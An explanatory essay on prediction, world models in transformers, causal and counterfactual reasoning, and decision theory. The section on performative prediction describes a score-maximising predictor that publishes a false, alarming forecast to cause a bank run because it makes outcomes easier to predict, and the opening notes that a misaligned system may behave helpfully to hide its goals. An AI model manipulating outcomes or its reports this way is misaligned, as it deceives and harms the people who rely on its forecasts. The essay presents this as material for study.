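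Inspecting a system's internals may resolve that trade-off. If the greenhouse controller's code contains the numbers 1/2 and 1/2 for the weather, and the same two numbers also set the watering schedule and appear on the grower's forecast screen, they are almost certainly beliefs. A system normally uses one set of beliefs for many purposes, while a double weight on hot-day temperatures would be no use in a forecast. The numbers in a trained neural network aren't labelled, which makes them much harder to interpret. MacDermott and colleagues thought in 2024 that inspecting a network's internals could eventually reveal goals more reliably than behaviour does, but that the methods were still in their infancy. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) gives a practical reason to develop them. A capable system with the wrong goal may behave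 helpfully because helpful behaviour serves that goal, so the better AI systems get, the less their good behaviour reveals about their goals.

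## Prediction

The maximum-entropy measure scores predictions of a system's behaviour by the logarithm of the probability they gave to what the system did. The same scoring rule works just as well for predictions of the weather or the next word of a novel, and developers use it to train language models.

A prediction is a conditional probability distribution, written P(x | e), where e is what the predictor has observed and x is something it hasn't. In the growers' records, for example, a predictor that knows nothing about a day should give hot weather a probability of 0.5, rising to 0.9 if it learns that the growers opened the vents. The day may be long past, since a prediction in this sense doesn't have to concern the future.

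### Log loss

The log loss of a prediction is minus the logarithm of the probability it gave to the outcome that occurred. Lower is better, and a predictor that was certain and right loses nothing. Suppose three predictors each use one fixed forecast for all the open-vent days:

| Probability given to hot weather | Loss on a hot day | Loss on a cool day | Average loss if 90% of days are hot |
|---|---|---|---|
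| 0.5 | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| 0.9 | 0.11 | 2.30 | 0.33 |
| 0.99 | 0.01 | 4.61 | 0.47 |

The overconfident predictor does better than the honest one on nine days out of ten but still does worse overall, because its loss on the tenth day is so large. Giving the true frequency always yields the lowest average loss. Scoring rules with this property are called strictly proper, and squared error is another. *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, 2023) notes that log loss is the same as the cross-entropy loss used to train large language models. Such a model predicts one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Because the logarithm of a product is a sum of logarithms, the model's loss on a whole text is the total of its losses on the tokens. A model that predicts every next token well has therefore also learned which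 whole texts are likely.

### An ideal predictor

Log loss grades predictions but doesn't explain how to make good ones. In 1964 the mathematician Ray Solomonoff described a method that would eventually do well on practically any data. Write the observations so far as a string of bits, x. Consider every program that a fixed computer could run, and keep those whose output begins with x. Give each program a weight of 2 to the minus its length in bits, which is the chance of producing it by tossing a coin for every bit. Then

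M(x) = Σ_{p : output of p begins with x} 2^{−length(p)}

P(next bit is b | x) = M(xb) / M(x)

where xb is the string x followed by b. (Some programs get stuck after printing x, so the probabilities for 0 and 1 need rescaling to add up to 1.)

Suppose the last six days were hot, cool, hot, cool, hot, cool, and only two programs fit this sequence. One is 12 bits long and alternates forever. The other is 20 bits long, alternates for six days and then stays cool. The shorter program has 2^8 = 256 times the weight of the longer one, so the probability that the seventh day is hot is 256/257. If the seventh day is cool, the first program no longer fits and the second gets all the weight. No program that fits gets a weight of zero, so the method can always revise its predictions.

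The main guarantee for Solomonoff's predictor is a bound on its total log loss. If a computable rule μ generates the data, possibly with some randomness, and the shortest program for μ has K bits, then M(x) is at least 2^{−K} · μ(x) for every x. Taking logarithms shows that the predictor's total log loss exceeds that of someone who knew μ from the start by at most K bits, however long the sequence gets. If the shortest program for the rule behind the weather has 1,000 bits, the excess over 10,000 days averages at most 0.1 bits a day.

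Nobody can run Solomonoff induction, because no algorithm can determine in general which programs will print the data. The weights also depend somewhat on the choice of universal computer, but switching to another changes program lengths by at most the length of a translator between the two. Solomonoff induction therefore serves as a standard for prediction and as the predictive part of AIXI, a theoretical agent that adds actions and rewards.

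In "strong general prediction", "strong" means that a predictor's log loss is close to the lowest anyone could achieve from the same evidence. A strong predictor can still be uncertain. With only the vents to go on, the lowest possible average loss is 0.33, and even the best predictor of a fair coin loses 0.69 on every toss. "General" means that the predictor is strong on many kinds of data, including kinds it has rarely encountered. That would include what people will do and write, and therefore their plans and arguments.

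Even perfect prediction would not include a preference among the outcomes or a tendency to collect evidence. It also would not automatically include predictions under interventions, which the decision rule needs. The best possible predictor of the growers' records would still report 28.8 degrees for days with open vents.

### Street maps

Even a predictor this good may not have worked out how the world works. In Solomonoff induction, two programs that print the same data keep the same relative weights forever, even if they compute the data from completely different accounts of the world. A low average loss can also hide large errors about rare situations. If a situation arises once in 10,000 days and the predictor gives only a 1% chance to what happens then, its average loss rises by less than 0.0005.

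Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, made the doubt precise for worlds with a finite number of states and fixed rules for moving between them. They prove that a model which always identifies exactly which next steps are possible has recovered the rules, but a model that is nearly always right can still be far from recovering them. In their example, players drop discs into seven columns, each 1,000 discs high, until the board is full. A model that ignores the board and picks a column at random makes a legal move in more than 99% of positions.

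They then trained transformers, the type of neural network behind most language models, on taxi journeys in Manhattan. The true world here is a street map with 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets, which the networks were never given. Each training sequence contained an origin, a destination and a list of directions such as "north, east". The pickup and drop-off points came from real rides, but the researchers constructed the routes as shortest paths, as shortest paths on maps with randomly altered distances, or as random walks.

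The models did extremely well on the usual tests. The next direction they rated most likely was a legal turn almost every time, and 97% of the routes from the model trained on shortest paths were the shortest. Vafa and colleagues added tests of compression and distinction. To test compression, they took two different routes to the same intersection, with the same destination, and checked whether the model allowed the same continuations after both. The distinction test used routes to different places and checked whether the model found the continuations that are possible from one place but not the other. They also forced detours by replacing some of the model's turns with the legal turn it had ranked lowest.

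| Training routes | Legal next turn | Compression | Distinction (recall) | Valid routes with 10% detours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest paths | about 100% | 0.10 | 0.20 | 6% |
| Altered shortest paths | about 100% | 0.05 | 0.24 | 4% |
| Random walks | about 100% | 0.50 | 1.00 | 100% |
| The true map | 100% | 1.00 | 1.00 | 100% |

A street map reconstructed from the random-walk model's routes contained streets running in impossible directions and flyovers that don't exist. Random errors don't explain this, because routes from the true map with errors added at the same rate gave a much better reconstruction.

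A model trained only on efficient journeys gets little training in what happens after a wrong turn, because its data rarely includes one. Random walks include many, and the model trained on them handled detours until they became very frequent. Similarly, in the board game Othello, a model trained on random games recovered far more of the board than one trained on championship games.

More training also helps, up to a point. *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* (Teoh, Tomar et al., 2025) repeated the random-walk experiment with six passes over the data instead of one, and compression rose to 0.65. It reached 0.71 when the network was also trained to predict its own next internal state, which rewards compact summaries of the past.

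Training a model to predict further ahead can, however, strengthen links that are absent from its training data. Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Consistent World Models with Multi-Token Prediction and Latent Semantic Enhancement*, trained a tiny model on two routes, A to C to E and B to D to E. When trained to predict only the next stop, the model learned only the moves it had seen. When also trained to predict two stops ahead, it strengthened a link from A to D, which neither route contained, because C and D both lead to E.

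### Planetary orbits

A network might memorise Manhattan's streets badly because they follow no simple law. This explanation can be tested on planetary orbits, which do follow one. Kepler could predict orbits by fitting ellipses, while Newton explained them with a force that also acts on falling apples. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) asked whether a transformer that has learned to predict orbits is more like Kepler or Newton.

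They trained a network with 109 million parameters on ten million simulated solar systems, each a sequence of 1,000 position observations. On new systems, its predictions explained more than 99.99% of the variation in position. The researchers then fine-tuned the network (trained it further on a new task) to output the gravitational force on each planet. They reasoned that a network that already represented Newton's laws should learn this easily and extend it correctly to new cases.

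Vafa and colleagues searched for the formula that best described the network's answers about the strength of gravity, and found a different one for each of five samples of solar systems. Three of the five formulas left out distance. The same search found Newton's law every time for a comparison model that received the true masses, positions and velocities. The researchers concluded that the network had learned a patchwork of rules of thumb rather than Newton's law.

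Two replies appeared in February 2026. Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, attribute the network's failure to the way it received its data. The original study cut each coordinate into 7,000 bins and treated each bin as a separate word, so at the start of training neighbouring positions were no more alike to the network than distant ones. Even after training, the network's map of space was so distorted that a circular orbit appeared as four fuzzy clouds, and computing an inverse-square law requires reliable distances. Liu and colleagues therefore gave a transformer the coordinates as ordinary numbers, and added noise during training to keep small errors from compounding.

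This produced Kepler. With the last 100 positions available, a simple linear readout of the network's internal activity recovered the dimensions of the ellipse almost perfectly (R² of about 0.998, where 1 is perfect) but the force only roughly (about 0.9). With just two positions the result was reversed, and the readout recovered the force with an R² of about 0.999. The reason is easy to see in the equations. For a short time step Δt, the next position is approximately

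r(t + Δt) ≈ 2r(t) − r(t − Δt) + a(t) · Δt²

where a is the acceleration due to gravity. A network that sees only two positions can hardly avoid computing a. With 100 positions it can continue the curve instead.

Kepler's method also predicted better. The networks with longer memories had lower errors, because an ellipse fitted to many points is less sensitive to noise. Choosing the more accurate network would therefore have meant choosing the one that represented force less well. Its model was not quite wrong, since planets do move in ellipses, but Liu and colleagues speculate that only a Newtonian model would generalise to radically new situations.

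The other reply concerns the measurement. In *The Observer Effect in World Models*, Internò, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026) argue that fine-tuning destroyed the knowledge it was supposed to reveal. They repeated the orbit experiment and applied a linear readout to the unchanged network. On 50 sets of unfamiliar systems, the readout's correlation with the true force was 0.91, compared with 0.05 for the fine-tuned network. The fine-tuning data contained only stars of a single mass, and the network adjusted to it by discarding information about speed and distance.

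A correlation of 0.91 accounts for only about 83% of the variation in force, and the readout was off by a quarter on average. So the network apparently contained a rough version of the force, which is compatible with the distorted map that Liu and colleagues found. This doesn't show that the network used that version, because a network can contain information that doesn't affect its predictions. That is why Vafa and colleagues tested how the network learns new tasks. If a little further training on narrow data is enough to erase the force, it will still be difficult to reuse the network for physics.

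All these networks are small by current standards, and each learned from one kind of data. The experiments show that accurate prediction doesn't guarantee a correct model of the world, but they aren't evidence that large language models lack one. A predictor trained on very varied data has fewer shortcuts available, much as training on random walks left fewer shortcuts than training on shortest paths.

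### Predictions that change what they predict

The predictions discussed so far do not affect the events they predict. This is true of predictions about planets, but people often change their behaviour after reading a forecast. Machine learning researchers use the term "performative prediction" when a forecast affects its own outcome. Fornasiere and colleagues list older names for much the same thing, including self-fulfilling prophecy in sociology and reflexivity in economics.

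Suppose a newspaper publishes a forecast q of the probability that a bank will suffer a run. If q is below 0.5, depositors stay calm and the true probability of a run is 0.05. If q is 0.5 or more, they rush to withdraw their money and the true probability is 0.95. A forecast of 0.3 would be wrong, because publishing it makes the probability 0.05. Only two forecasts, 0.05 and 0.95, are self-confirming, meaning that they are still correct after publication.

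Accuracy can't settle which to publish. When the true probability is p, the expected squared error of a forecast q is

p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q²

which comes to p(1 − p) if q = p. That is 0.05 × 0.95 = 0.0475 for the first forecast and 0.95 × 0.05 = 0.0475 for the second. The expected log loss is the same for both as well, at 0.20. Yet one forecast probably leaves the bank standing and the other probably ruins it, so something other than accuracy has to decide.

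Which self-fulfilling forecast a predictor settles on may be an accident. Suppose developers repeatedly retrain a predictor of bank runs on what happened after its earlier forecasts. If it starts by forecasting a run with probability 0.3, runs happen 5% of the time, so its forecast moves to 0.05 and stays there. If it starts at 0.6, it ends up at 0.95. The starting forecast determines whether a run is likely, although nothing in the process compares the two outcomes.

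A predictor that works out the effect of each forecast and picks the one with the best expected score behaves differently. If an alarming forecast made the probability of a run 0.99 instead of 0.95, its expected squared error would fall to 0.99 × 0.01 = 0.0099, about a fifth of the calming forecast's error. This predictor would then forecast a run, and thereby cause one, because the outcome is easier to predict after an alarming forecast than after a calming one. The retrained predictor that started at 0.3 would keep forecasting 0.05.

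A forecaster can even get a better score by being dishonest. Oesterheld and colleagues have a bank example of their own, in which the probability of a run rises smoothly with the forecast and the self-confirming forecasts are 0.1, 0.6 and 0.9. Forecasting either 0.1 or 0.9 has an expected squared error of 0.09. Forecasting a run with certainty raises its true probability to 0.946 and has an expected squared error of 0.054. That forecast is false, but the exaggeration makes the outcome more predictable, which reduces the expected error by more than the inaccuracy adds.

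They prove that, under fairly mild assumptions about how forecasts affect outcomes, a forecast that maximises the expected score is almost never self-confirming unless it assigns some outcome a probability of zero. If there are only two outcomes and the forecast's influence is limited, a carefully designed scoring rule can make the score-maximising forecast as close to honest as desired. No scoring rule can guarantee this with three or more outcomes.

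Sometimes no forecast can be correct once someone acts on it. Suppose a grower opens the greenhouse vents whenever the screen shows a forecast above 33 degrees. On a hot day, the greenhouse reaches 30 degrees with the vents open and 36 with them closed. Any forecast above 33 will be wrong because the grower opens the vents, and any forecast of 33 or below will be wrong because they stay closed.

The bank example shows that a system that only predicts can still affect what happens. Publishing a forecast is an intervention wherever people act on it, and accuracy alone may not determine which intervention to make. But the example doesn't show that predictors have goals. The forecast affects the bank because readers act on it. If the newspaper didn't publish it, the probability of a run would no longer depend on q, and only one forecast would be correct. The retrained predictor has an enormous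 effect on the bank but fails the adaptation test, because raising the score available from a panic doesn't change its forecast. The score-maximising predictor passes, and its goal is to make the world predictable.

The two predictors could publish identical forecasts for years and differ only when a forecast can affect the outcome it predicts. To exploit such a case, the second predictor needs a good P(run | e) and also the probability of a run if it publishes q, for values of q that it may never have published. It then has to choose among those values by score. Training rules that keep a predictor indifferent to its effects are meant to prevent that choice.

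## Counterfactual reasoning

A predictor that chooses its forecasts of bank runs by score has to work out what would follow from forecasts it has never published. This is one kind of counterfactual reasoning. The term covers at least three activities, which people often run together:

- predicting the effect of an intervention, such as how warm the greenhouse will be if the controller opens the vents;
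- working out what would have happened in a case already observed, such as how warm the greenhouse would have been yesterday with the vents closed;
- reasoning about actions that the agent itself will not in fact take, which gets difficult if the agent can predict its own choice.

### Pearl's three levels

The computer scientist Judea Pearl divides causal questions into three levels: association, intervention and counterfactual. *Theoretical Impediments to Machine Learning With Seven Sparks from the Causal Revolution* (2018) illustrates association with customers who buy toothpaste and are therefore more likely to buy floss, which a shop can read straight off its sales data. *Generalizing Causal Decision-Making* (2026) pairs the levels with seeing, doing and imagining. In the greenhouse they look like this:

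| Level | Question | Notation | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Association | How warm is it on days when the growers opened the vents? | E[T \| open] | 28.8 |
| Intervention | How warm will it be if the controller opens the vents? | E[T \| do(open)] | 24 |
| Counterfactual | Yesterday the vents were open and it was 30 degrees. How warm would it have been with them closed? | E[T_closed \| open, T = 30] | 36 |

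Association and intervention give different answers because open vents in the growers' records are evidence of a hot day, while the controller's own decision to open them tells us nothing about the weather. For closed vents, the records give 23.4 degrees and the intervention gives 29, so conditioning on the action favours closing the vents and intervening favours opening them. Statisticians call this kind of reversal Simpson's paradox. *Ice Cream Doesn't Cause Drowning* (2025), a benchmark for language models, includes a medical version in which a drug looks beneficial overall but harms patients in every age group.

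In a causal diagram of the greenhouse, arrows run from the weather to the vents, from the weather to the temperature, and from the vents to the temperature. The operation do(open) deletes the arrow from the weather to the vents, fixes the vents open and leaves the rest of the diagram unchanged. Conditioning keeps that arrow, so learning the position of the vents changes the probability of hot weather. *A cubical formalisation of topos causal models* (2026) includes a machine-checked proof for an extreme case, in which a common cause fully determines two events. Observing one event makes the other certain, but intervening to bring about the first leaves the probability of the second unchanged.

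The question about yesterday needs an extra step, abduction, which infers the hidden facts from what happened. *Executable Counterfactuals* (Vashishtha, Dai and colleagues, 2025) follows Pearl in dividing counterfactual reasoning into abduction, intervention and prediction. With the vents open, only a hot day reaches 30 degrees, so abduction shows that yesterday was hot. Intervention then closes the vents but keeps the hot weather, and prediction gives 36 degrees. Without abduction, the answer would be 29 degrees, the average for closed vents over all kinds of weather.

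### What data can settle

A model that can answer counterfactual questions can also answer questions about interventions and associations, but the reverse doesn't hold. *Multi-Level Causal Embeddings* (2026) states the general rule that a question at one level does not reduce to the level below. The formal version is the Causal Hierarchy Theorem, which *Exogenous Isomorphism for Counterfactual Identifiability* (2025) credits to Bareinboim and colleagues. *A Topological Perspective on Causal Inference* (2021) adds that, without assumptions, observational data never determine all the facts about interventions.

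To see why, suppose the growers recorded only the vents and the temperature. Now imagine a second greenhouse where the growers toss a coin each morning to decide whether to open the vents, and open vents usually let in hot exhaust from a boiler next door. With suitable numbers, its records would match those of the first exactly, with an average of 28.8 degrees for open vents and 23.4 for closed ones. But in the second greenhouse, opening the vents heats the house, so the controller should keep them shut. The controller could not determine which greenhouse it was in from the records alone, however well it predicted them.

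Recording the weather helps, but only with an assumption about whether the weather influences the vents or the vents influence the weather. If the weather influences the vents, the full records imply that opening them gives 24 degrees. If the vents influenced the weather, the same records would imply 28.8. The first assumption is right, but the records alone don't show this. An experiment avoids the need for the assumption. If the controller tosses a coin each morning to decide whether to open the vents, half of its open-vent days will be hot and the average temperature on those days will be 24 degrees.

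Experiments don't settle everything either. Suppose a trial finds that half the seedlings wilt with the vents open and half wilt with them closed. Perhaps half the seedlings are sickly and wilt regardless. Or perhaps half can't stand draughts and wilt only if the vents are open, while the rest can't stand heat and wilt only if they are closed. Both explanations predict the same result for every trial of this kind. Yet they disagree about whether a seedling that wilted under open vents would have survived under closed ones. On the sickly explanation it would have wilted anyway, and on the other it would have lived. (The gap does close in special cases, such as a causal model that leaves nothing to chance.)

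The decision rule only needs interventional predictions. A controller that predicts 24 and 29 will open the vents whether or not it can answer counterfactual questions about yesterday. Moruzzi (2022), in *Climbing the Ladder*, argues instead that a system must reach Pearl's top level to count as an agent. Her example is Bob, who lost weight by playing basketball and asks whether he would lose weight by cycling. She treats this as counterfactual thinking because Bob has never cycled, but by Pearl's definitions it's a question about an intervention he hasn't tried yet. Another of her examples does belong at the top level, because Bob asks whether he would have gained weight if he had eaten less on holiday in Italy. The answer helps him identify what went wrong. So the top level seems more useful for learning from single events and assigning blame than for choosing actions.

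### Sequence models that treat their actions as evidence

A controller that confuses conditioning with intervening may make more than one bad choice, because it can then draw conclusions from its own choice. Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues (2021), in *Shaking the foundations*, showed how this happens in sequence models, including language models. One of two boxes contains a prize and the other a frog. An expert knows where the prize is and always opens that box, and a model learns from records that leave out what the expert knew.

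The model predicts the expert correctly. It assigns probability 1/2 to the expert opening each box, and once the expert opens one, it predicts a prize. But it makes a mistake when it plays the game itself by sampling from its predictions of the expert. If it picks box 1, it treats the pick as if the expert had made it, and so predicts with certainty that box 1 contains the prize. The true probability is 1/2, because the model picked at random, and the same error occurs if it picks box 2.

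Ortega and colleagues' remedy is to treat the model's own actions as interventions, while it continues to condition on whatever it observes. Write θ for the hidden fact, a for the action and o for the result. The two ways of updating are

P(θ | a, o) ∝ P(θ) · P(a | θ) · P(o | θ, a)

P(θ | do(a), o) ∝ P(θ) · P(o | θ, a)

The factor P(a | θ) represents the evidence that an expert's choice provides. The model's own choice provides no such evidence, so the lower formula omits this factor, and the predicted chance of a prize is 1/2 again. The model can still learn from the results of its actions. If it finds a frog in box 1, it can use the formula to infer that the prize is in box 2. Ortega and colleagues point to a parallel in the brain, which sends its sensory system a copy of each motor command, and this may be why people can't tickle themselves.

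Suppose the greenhouse growers also turned on misters on hot days, and a sequence model learns to imitate them without weather data. The model opens the vents at random with probability 0.5. It then infers from the open vents that the day is hot with probability 0.9, so it probably turns on the misters. But half of the days when it opens the vents are cool.

Douglas, Karwowski and colleagues (2024), in *Limitations of Agents Simulated by Predictive Models*, call these errors auto-suggestive delusions and suggest that language models make them too. For example, a model asked who wrote a research paper might guess "Maxwell". Because the people who wrote its training text usually knew the names they gave, the model then treats its own guess as good evidence that Maxwell wrote the paper, and continues accordingly.

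Such delusions arise only when the expert saw something the model can't see. Otherwise, conditioning and intervening give the same answer. A controller that knows the day is hot, for example, will predict 30 degrees for open vents either way. Ortega and colleagues note that observations are often rich enough to reveal the hidden fact, which would limit the damage in practice.

### Agents that expect to play badly

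Douglas and colleagues also found a failure that can occur even when no facts about the world are hidden. A player picks diamonds or hearts in each of three rounds. Picking diamonds all three times always wins, any sequence starting with hearts wins half the time, and every other sequence loses. The best strategy is to pick diamonds in every round.

A perfect predictor trained on players who pick at random can be turned into an agent by having it predict what a winning player would do. A random player starts with diamonds and wins with probability 1/2 × 1/4 = 1/8, and starts with hearts and wins with probability 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/4. Two thirds of winners therefore started with hearts, so the agent starts with hearts two thirds of the time. This is a mistake, because the agent would play the remaining rounds perfectly after starting with diamonds, but it chooses as if a random player would play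 them. Douglas and colleagues call this predictor-policy incoherence.

A bigger model or more records of the same players wouldn't help, since the predictor is already perfect. Retraining the predictor on its own winning games does help:

| Agent | Chance of starting with diamonds | Chance of winning |
|---|---|---|
| Random player | 1/2 | 0.38 |
| Predictor asked for a winning player | 1/3 | 0.67 |
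| Retrained once on its own wins | 1/2 | 0.75 |
| Retrained twice | 2/3 | 0.83 |
| Retrained three times | 4/5 | 0.90 |

Every round doubles the odds of diamonds. Douglas and colleagues prove that in games with finitely many states and steps, this process converges on an optimal policy as long as the original players sometimes tried every action.

They tested both failures on small transformers. One experiment used a padlock with 15 switches, where the correct setting of five switches varied from game to game and only the experts knew it. The model learned to predict that the lock would open once it had flipped those switches. Training on its own attempts reduced their measure of this overconfidence from 1.39 to 0.18. The model's success rate barely changed, from 16% to 17%, because the training didn't give it the correct setting. In noughts and crosses against a random opponent, two rounds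 of retraining raised the average score of a model playing first from 0.71 to 0.83, where a win counts as 1 and a draw as 0.5.

These are toy games, but the methods that turn a language model into an assistant also typically train it on its own outputs. Douglas and colleagues suggest that this may be one reason the methods work. If so, the model learns some of the causal knowledge it needs for acting from its own actions.

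### Causal reasoning in language models

A system may still learn some counterfactual reasoning from passive data. *Evidence-Type Competition* (Xun, 2026) cites a 2023 study by Lampinen and colleagues in which agents learned strategies for experimenting from purely passive data, provided they could intervene once deployed. Xun's own experiments concern models that can't intervene and must rely on the records they are given.

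Xun trained small transformers on simulated worlds and tested them on 50 worlds that resembled the greenhouse. A hidden common cause made X and Y move in opposite directions in the observations, although raising X raised Y. For each question, a model received four records and had to give the value of Y after someone set X. The models differed in the kind of records they received.

| Records supplied with the question | Right direction | No clear effect | Wrong direction |
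|---|---|---|---|
| Observations only | 7 | 14 | 29 |
| Half observations, half interventions on X | 18 | 13 | 19 |
| Interventions on X only | 41 | 5 | 4 |

As expected, the models given only observations did badly, because observations alone don't determine the answer. The failure on mixed records is more informative, because those records included interventions that indicated the correct direction. When Xun deleted the observations from the mixed records, the same model, without retraining, got the direction right in seven of nine worlds. It had apparently learned to use interventional evidence, but the correlations overrode it. A larger model, with 0.93 billion parameters, had the same problem. This is a single-author preprint on artificial worlds, so it's only suggestive about commercial language models.

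Vashishtha and colleagues gave commercial models a cleaner test of the distinction between intervention and counterfactual. They generated short Python programs with a visible input x and a hidden number r. For example, one program, with r between 2 and 8, returns x + r if x is above 15 and r is below 5, r × x if x is above 15 and r is at least 5, and r − x otherwise. The model is told that the program returned 23 with x = 20, and is asked what it would have returned with x = 10. The model has to infer that r was 3, keep it at 3, and compute 3 − 10 = −7. The interventional version uses the same program but reveals r. Running the code gives the correct answers, so grading requires no human or AI judgement. If several values of r fit the observed output, the model should list every possible answer.

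Accuracy was 25 to 40% lower on the counterfactual questions than on the interventional ones, even for OpenAI's o4-mini and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4. On the counterfactual questions, o4-mini gave exactly the right set of answers for 76% of simple programs and 74% of programs with loops, but only 42% of programs with three hidden numbers. Failures usually occurred during abduction. Some models tried every value of r, and others assumed a value when the problem looked too hard.

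Vashishtha and colleagues trained a smaller model, with 7 billion parameters, to imitate a stronger model's worked solutions to simple programs. Its exact score on such programs rose from 14% to 59%, but its score fell slightly on programs with loops, which weren't part of this training. Reinforcement learning on the same simple programs raised the score on them to 68%, and also improved the results on programs with loops and on word problems.

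The test may overstate how much difficulty is specific to counterfactuals. Inferring r means running a program backwards, which is often harder than running it forwards for reasons unrelated to causation. The interventional version is also fairly easy, because a model given every input only has to execute the code. Unlike the greenhouse controller, it doesn't have to separate an effect from a correlation.

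All of these models date from 2025 or earlier. Wang, Du and colleagues (*The Illusion of What If*, 2026) tested newer models on 220 open-ended questions, such as what would have happened if smartphones had never caught on. GPT-5.5 scored highest, with 65 out of 100. Such questions have no single right answer, so another OpenAI model, GPT-5.4, graded how well the answers supported their causal claims and covered the expected points. This makes the score weaker evidence than the code results, though the test's questions are closer to those people ask.

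### The five-and-ten problem

All of these tests treat the action as an input from outside the system under study. In *Embedded Agency*, Demski and Garrabrant (2019) ask what happens if the agent is part of the system. They contrast Alexei, who plays a video game, with Emmy, who lives inside the world she acts on. For Alexei, the game is a function that turns button presses into pictures, and he can look for the best input. Emmy has no such function, because her choice is a fact about the world and she will only ever make one.

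In their example, an agent can take either $5 or $10 and only cares about money. It knows its own source code and the code of its world, which pays out whatever the agent takes. The agent searches for proofs of statements of the form "if I take $5, I get x, and if I take $10, I get y". It takes the $5 if it finds a proof with x greater than y, and otherwise takes the $10. With a long enough search, it takes the $5, even though it seems certain to take the $10. Let S be the statement "if the agent takes $5, it gets $5, and if it takes $10, it gets $0".

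1. Suppose S has a proof. The agent will find it and take the $5, because 5 is more than 0.
2. The first half of S is then true, since the agent takes $5 and gets $5.
3. The second half is also true. The agent doesn't take the $10, and in ordinary logic an "if" statement with a false condition counts as true whatever comes after it.
4. So if S has a proof, S is true. The agent can prove this much by studying the two programs.
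5. Löb's theorem, a result in logic from 1955, states that if a system can prove "if S has a proof, then S is true", it can prove S. In symbols, with □ for "is provable", □(□S → S) → □S.
6. So S does have a proof, and the agent finds it and takes the $5.

The agent rejects the $10 because of a statement that is true only because it rejects the $10. Demski and Garrabrant call this a spurious counterfactual. The agent has made no logical error, and thinking for longer won't change its decision.

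Using probabilities doesn't remove the difficulty. An agent that is certain it won't take the $10 has P(take $10) = 0, so the probability of any outcome given that it takes the $10 is 0/0. If the agent is slightly uncertain, the probability is defined but may still not be sensible. Suppose an agent is sure that it always turns left unless a cosmic ray damages its circuits. It may expect turning right to go terribly, because it would only turn right if it were broken. If it always turns left for that reason, it has never properly considered turning right.

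Another remedy is to make the agent occasionally take a random action, at moments it can't predict. This gives it real experience of every option and often works. But a random action may have different consequences from the same action taken as a policy. Demski and Garrabrant imagine an agent applying to be a security guard, with an interviewer who can read its source code. The interviewer would reject an agent whose policy was to steal, but a single random theft might go unpunished because nobody could have foreseen it.

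People easily take the $10. Someone asked to imagine taking the $5 may think they would have to be blind to do it, but still sees that they would end up with less money. The calculation is just as easy from outside the problem, because a programmer can replace the agent's output with "10", run the world's code and see it pay $10. The do( ) operator makes this kind of replacement, which requires someone to have already decided which part of the world is the agent's choice and to disconnect it from its causes. Demski and Garrabrant take the example to show that nobody has a full theory of what an agent does when it considers an option it will reject, and they don't predict that advanced machines will take the $5.

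### Three decision theories

Even if an agent can separate its choice from the world, it's unclear what it should hold fixed when it varies that choice. Newcomb's problem, which the philosopher Robert Nozick published in 1969, illustrates this. A transparent box contains $1,000. An opaque box contains $1,000,000 if a predictor expected you to take only that box, and nothing if it expected you to take both. The predictor has already filled the boxes, and it is right 99% of the time.

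Under evidential decision theory, an agent treats its choice as evidence and weights each outcome by P(o | a). Taking one box is worth 0.99 × $1,000,000 = $990,000, and taking both is worth 0.01 × $1,000,000 + $1,000 = $11,000, so the agent should take one.

Causal decision theory uses P(o | do(a)) and holds fixed everything the act doesn't cause, including the contents of the boxes. If the probability that the million is there is p, taking one box is worth $1,000,000 × p and taking both is worth $1,000,000 × p + $1,000. The theory therefore recommends taking both, whatever p is.

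Functional decision theory, which Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares proposed in 2017, intervenes on the output of the agent's decision procedure rather than on the act. In Newcomb's problem, the predictor presumably succeeded by modelling that procedure, so a different output would have meant a different prediction. Functional decision theory therefore recommends taking one box, as evidential decision theory does.

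Evidential decision theory can disagree with causal and functional decision theory when a choice is a symptom of something. Suppose a gene causes both a taste for smoking and cancer, and smoking itself is harmless. Evidential decision theory seems to recommend against smoking, because smokers are more likely to have the gene. Causal and functional decision theory both allow smoking, since neither the act nor the decision procedure affects who has the gene.

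| Theory | What it varies | Newcomb's problem | Smoking gene |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evidential | Nothing; it conditions on the act | One box | Abstain, on the simplest reading |
| Causal | The act and its effects | Both boxes | Smoke |
| Functional | The output of the decision procedure and whatever depends on it | One box | Smoke |

The greenhouse example has the same structure as the smoking gene problem, with the weather in place of the gene. The controller shuts the vents because it applies statistics about growers to itself, a mistake that evidential decision theory doesn't require. A careful evidential reasoner would notice that it hasn't seen the sky, so its own choice isn't evidence about the weather. Conditional on opening the vents, it would then predict 24 degrees, the same as under intervention. Defenders of the theory similarly reply that someone who already feels the urge to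 smoke learns nothing more about their genes by giving in to it.

Each theory has a drawback. Causal decision theorists reliably end up with less money in Newcomb's problem, although they can reply that the predictor rewards irrationality. Applying functional decision theory requires knowing what would follow if a program gave a different output from the one it gives. If the program and its input are fixed, a different output is logically impossible, which is the same difficulty as in the five-and-ten problem. The theory also requires knowing how far the agent's choice determines the behaviour of similar but not identical systems. Demski and Garrabrant mention the idea that control is complete over exact copies and falls off sharply with dissimilarity, but they don't know how this would work.

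An agent may even have to imagine observations other than the ones it made. In another of Demski and Garrabrant's examples, Alice gets a high or low card and may show it to Bob, who then states his probability p that it's high. Alice always loses p² dollars. If she has a low card, showing it costs her nothing. But if she always shows low cards, Bob will know that a hidden card is high, so she will lose $1 whenever she gets a high card, or 50 cents on average. If she never shows her card, Bob says 0.5 and she loses 25 cents every time. Under updateless decision theory, a relative of functional decision theory, Alice follows the plan that would have looked best before she saw the card. She therefore keeps a low card hidden because that policy would have reduced her loss if the card had been high, even though she already knows it isn't.

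### One capacity or several

In each of these kinds of reasoning, the system takes a model of the world, changes one part, keeps some other parts fixed and works out the rest. The kinds differ in what they change and what they keep fixed. In the question about yesterday, the reasoner keeps everything it has inferred about the actual day. Causal decision theory keeps fixed whatever the act doesn't cause, while functional decision theory lets other agents' predictions change too. A system could do one of these well and another badly, as the models in Vashishtha and colleagues' tests did, so "counterfactual reasoning" seems better understood as a family of abilities. The decision rule uses one of these abilities, interventional prediction, and causal decision theory is the standard reading of that rule.

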